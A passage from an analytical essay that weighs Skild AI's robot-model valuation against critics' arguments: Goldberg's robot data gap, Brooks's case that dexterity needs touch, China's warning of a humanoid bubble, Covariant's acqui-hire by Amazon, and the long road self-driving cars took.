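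Senkut and Detweiler acknowledged the uncertainty, writing that a general robot model "simply wasn't possible a few years ago" and "might be today". That is a reasonable basis for a bet at a $1.5 billion valuation, which required Skild AI to become worth only $28.5 billion on the same assumptions as the 20% case. The Series C investors bought in at more than nine times that valuation and published much less of their reasoning. SoftBank's comment in the press release, for example, praises Skild AI's work on "foundational technology" without discussing the price.

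### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, thinks general-purpose robots will come but doubts that investors will want to wait for them. He estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest collection of robot data he knew of in August 2025 contained about one year of data.

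He doubts that companies can fill the gap with substitutes. Simulation works well for walking, flying and backflips. But when a gripper touches an object, the result depends on tiny deformations and changes in friction that simulators get wrong, and an error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but recovering precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images is an unsolved problem. Teleoperation produces accurate data, but too slowly.

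Skild AI agrees that robot data is scarce. The disagreement is over how well the substitutes work.

The amount of data has grown quickly since Goldberg wrote. The largest run in Skild AI's video-prompt experiment used 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, and Pathak has spoken of millions of hours in all. Figure collects 81 minutes of human video every second, a rate that would produce 100,000 years' worth in about 21 years. Much of this data is the kind Goldberg considers unreliable, but S1's results on unfamiliar tasks suggest that a model can learn useful things from a mixture of imperfect sources.

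The comparison with language models may also overstate how much robot data companies need. Physical Intelligence built π0.7 on a model that had already learned from text and images, so π0.7 didn't need robot data to learn what a sweet potato looks like. But Goldberg argues in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that physical work is more complex than language and will need more data. Nobody yet knows which effect is larger.

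Goldberg proposes combining learned models with conventional engineering, so that robots become reliable enough to sell and then collect data as they work. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, which does this with package-sorting robots, so he has a commercial interest in the approach. Ambi collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages.

Skild AI could close the gap quickly this way if it sold enough robots. With 500 robots working 20 hours a day, recording 100,000 years of data would take 240 years. With 12,000 it would take ten years, and with the 355,000 robots in the 50% case it would take about four months. The hard part is therefore selling the first 10,000 or so robots, which would also have to do varied work.

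Timing is a bigger threat to the price. Goldberg told The Robot Report that humanoid surgeons and butlers would not arrive within two, five or even ten years. In *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*, Goldberg and Euchner (2026) argued again that robotics has a data shortage, in the same month that Skild AI announced its Series C. If success took 12 years instead of seven, the required exit value in the 20% case would double to $535 billion. But Skild AI already sells robots for simpler jobs, so its revenue could grow well before robots can do everything.

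### Can a robot learn dexterity without touch?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who helped create the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts that more of the same kind of data would be enough. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that companies are recording the wrong thing, because videos show how hands move but not what the hands feel.

His argument starts with machine learning's successes in speech, images and text. In each case, he writes, engineers already had a good way to capture the relevant information. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound people need to hear to understand speech, and writing had turned language into symbols that anyone could store. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record, transmit and replay touch.

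Touch is also complicated. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman needed seven seconds to take a match from a box and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. He adds that most companies teach a robot to go straight from what it senses to its next movement, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

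Brooks concludes that humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years from profitable use. He has decades of experience with robot hands, but he also runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why it doesn't build humanoids.

His argument is aimed mainly at humanoids that learn from video, and Skild AI's business doesn't depend on such robots. An arm with a simple two-fingered gripper can fasten screws or move parts. The match experiment also supports a less pessimistic reading, since the woman did light the match with numb fingertips, using her eyes and the feeling in the rest of her hand. Robots without touch might manage many tasks slowly, although working slowly raises costs on a production line.

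Companies and researchers have also begun to collect better data. Brooks praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's laboratory at MIT, in which a person wears a glove attached to a robot hand and moves its fingers by moving their own. Sensors on the robot hand record what it touches. Agrawal also co-founded Eka Robotics, whose gripper measures force, and Skild AI now uses data from gloves to train S1. These systems have far fewer than the 17,000 sensors in a human hand, but because of the glove data, Brooks's description of companies training only on video fits Skild AI less well in 2026.

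If Brooks is right about hands, Skild AI would lose the jobs that need delicate fingers, including much of the repair and care work that investors describe. It might still reach $10.6 billion in revenue from simpler work. Factories already use millions of robots with no sense of touch, though many repeat one movement and hardly need a learned model.

### China's warning about a humanoid bubble

On 27 November 2025, less than two months before Skild AI announced its new valuation, China's main economic planning agency warned about overinvestment in humanoids. Xinhua's *China to promote sound, orderly development of embodied intelligence industry* (2025) reports that the country had more than 150 humanoid companies, over half of them start-ups or firms from other industries. Li Chao, a spokesperson for the agency, said the technology, its uses and the business models were still immature, and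 warned that a flood of similar products could leave less room for research.

Such warnings are rare. Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025) compares the humanoid robot boom with earlier Chinese booms in bike-sharing and semiconductors, many of which ended with smaller companies failing. Shares in UBTech, which could gain if weaker rivals closed, rose more than 4% the next day, which suggests investors expected a similar outcome.

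The Chinese government still promised more support for research and testing, and MERICS, a German institute that studies China, notes that robots with AI are a priority in the country's new five-year plan. Xinhua cites a government research centre's forecast that the Chinese market will reach about $56.5 billion in 2030. Skild AI's $26.6 billion in revenue would be almost half of that.

Evidence from the following year is mixed. Unitree stayed profitable, but UBTech's sales of full-size humanoids dipped. According to 周, more than 20 Chinese companies in the field were each valued above $1.5 billion by October, which puts their combined value above $30 billion. Unitree, one of the most successful, had revenue of $271 million in nine months.

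A collapse among Chinese robot makers could help Skild AI at first by making robots cheaper. But it could also scare off the investors Skild AI needs for its next round, and bankrupt manufacturers couldn't repair the robots they had sold. The agency's warning applies less directly to Skild AI than to a company that makes humanoids, because the agency was mainly worried about similar robot bodies and Skild AI sells a model.

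### Covariant sold much of the same idea

Covariant, founded in 2017, built a robot model before Skild AI existed. The Covariant Brain controlled robots that picked and sorted goods in warehouses, and it learned from the whole fleet. According to Contrary Research, Covariant raised $222 million and was valued at $625 million.

In August 2024 Amazon announced that it had hired Covariant's founders and about a quarter of its employees, and licensed its models. The licence wasn't exclusive, so Covariant could still sell to others. But a company that loses its founders is much less likely to become worth many times its valuation, even with a good model and years of data from real warehouses.

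Amazon invested in Skild AI's Series A a month before its Covariant deal. It could therefore become a customer, an acquirer or a competitor, and after that deal it needed Skild AI less for warehouse robots.

Skild AI has more protection against this outcome. It has raised about ten times as much money, works in several industries and has a newer kind of model that learns from far more varied data. It can afford to keep training for years without needing a rescue. But its high valuation makes a sale that repays investors harder. A buyer could have repaid all of Covariant's investors for $222 million. Repaying Skild AI's would take about $2.2 billion, and few companies would pay that for a model that had won too few customers.

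### Self-driving cars took longer and cost some investors everything

Google began its self-driving project, now Waymo, in 2009. Goldberg said in 2025 that it was running robotaxis in several American cities, with people ready to guide a car remotely when it encounters something unfamiliar. Even Brooks writes that people now expect robotaxis to drive in cities as well as humans do. The technology worked, but it took about 16 years. If Skild AI took that long, the required exit value in the 20% case would be $936 billion.

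Even if a general robot model succeeds, Skild AI's investors may have backed the wrong company, because Physical Intelligence, Google or a company that doesn't exist yet could build it instead. This happened to investors in self-driving cars. They valued Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, at about $30 billion in 2021, but General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work at the end of 2024, while Waymo kept expanding.

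Factory robots have an easier path to market than self-driving cars. A car has to handle whatever happens on a public road, where a mistake can kill someone, while a robot arm behind a barrier can stop and wait for help. Goldberg notes that Ambi's sorting robots drop a package a few times an hour and still do useful work. If one person earning $60,000 a year could look after 20 of Skild AI's robots, that help would cost $3,000 per robot, a tenth of the illustrative software fee.

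This is also why Skild AI had customers about two years after its founding. Tutova, who interviewed Gupta, writes that he expects the big breakthrough in robotics to arrive "one deployment at a time". Homes are more like roads, because they are all different and have children and pets in them. Brooks told *Forbes* in 2026 that he wouldn't let a humanoid near his grandchildren. The more investors expect Skild AI's future revenue to come from homes, the more seriously they should take the 16 years Waymo needed.
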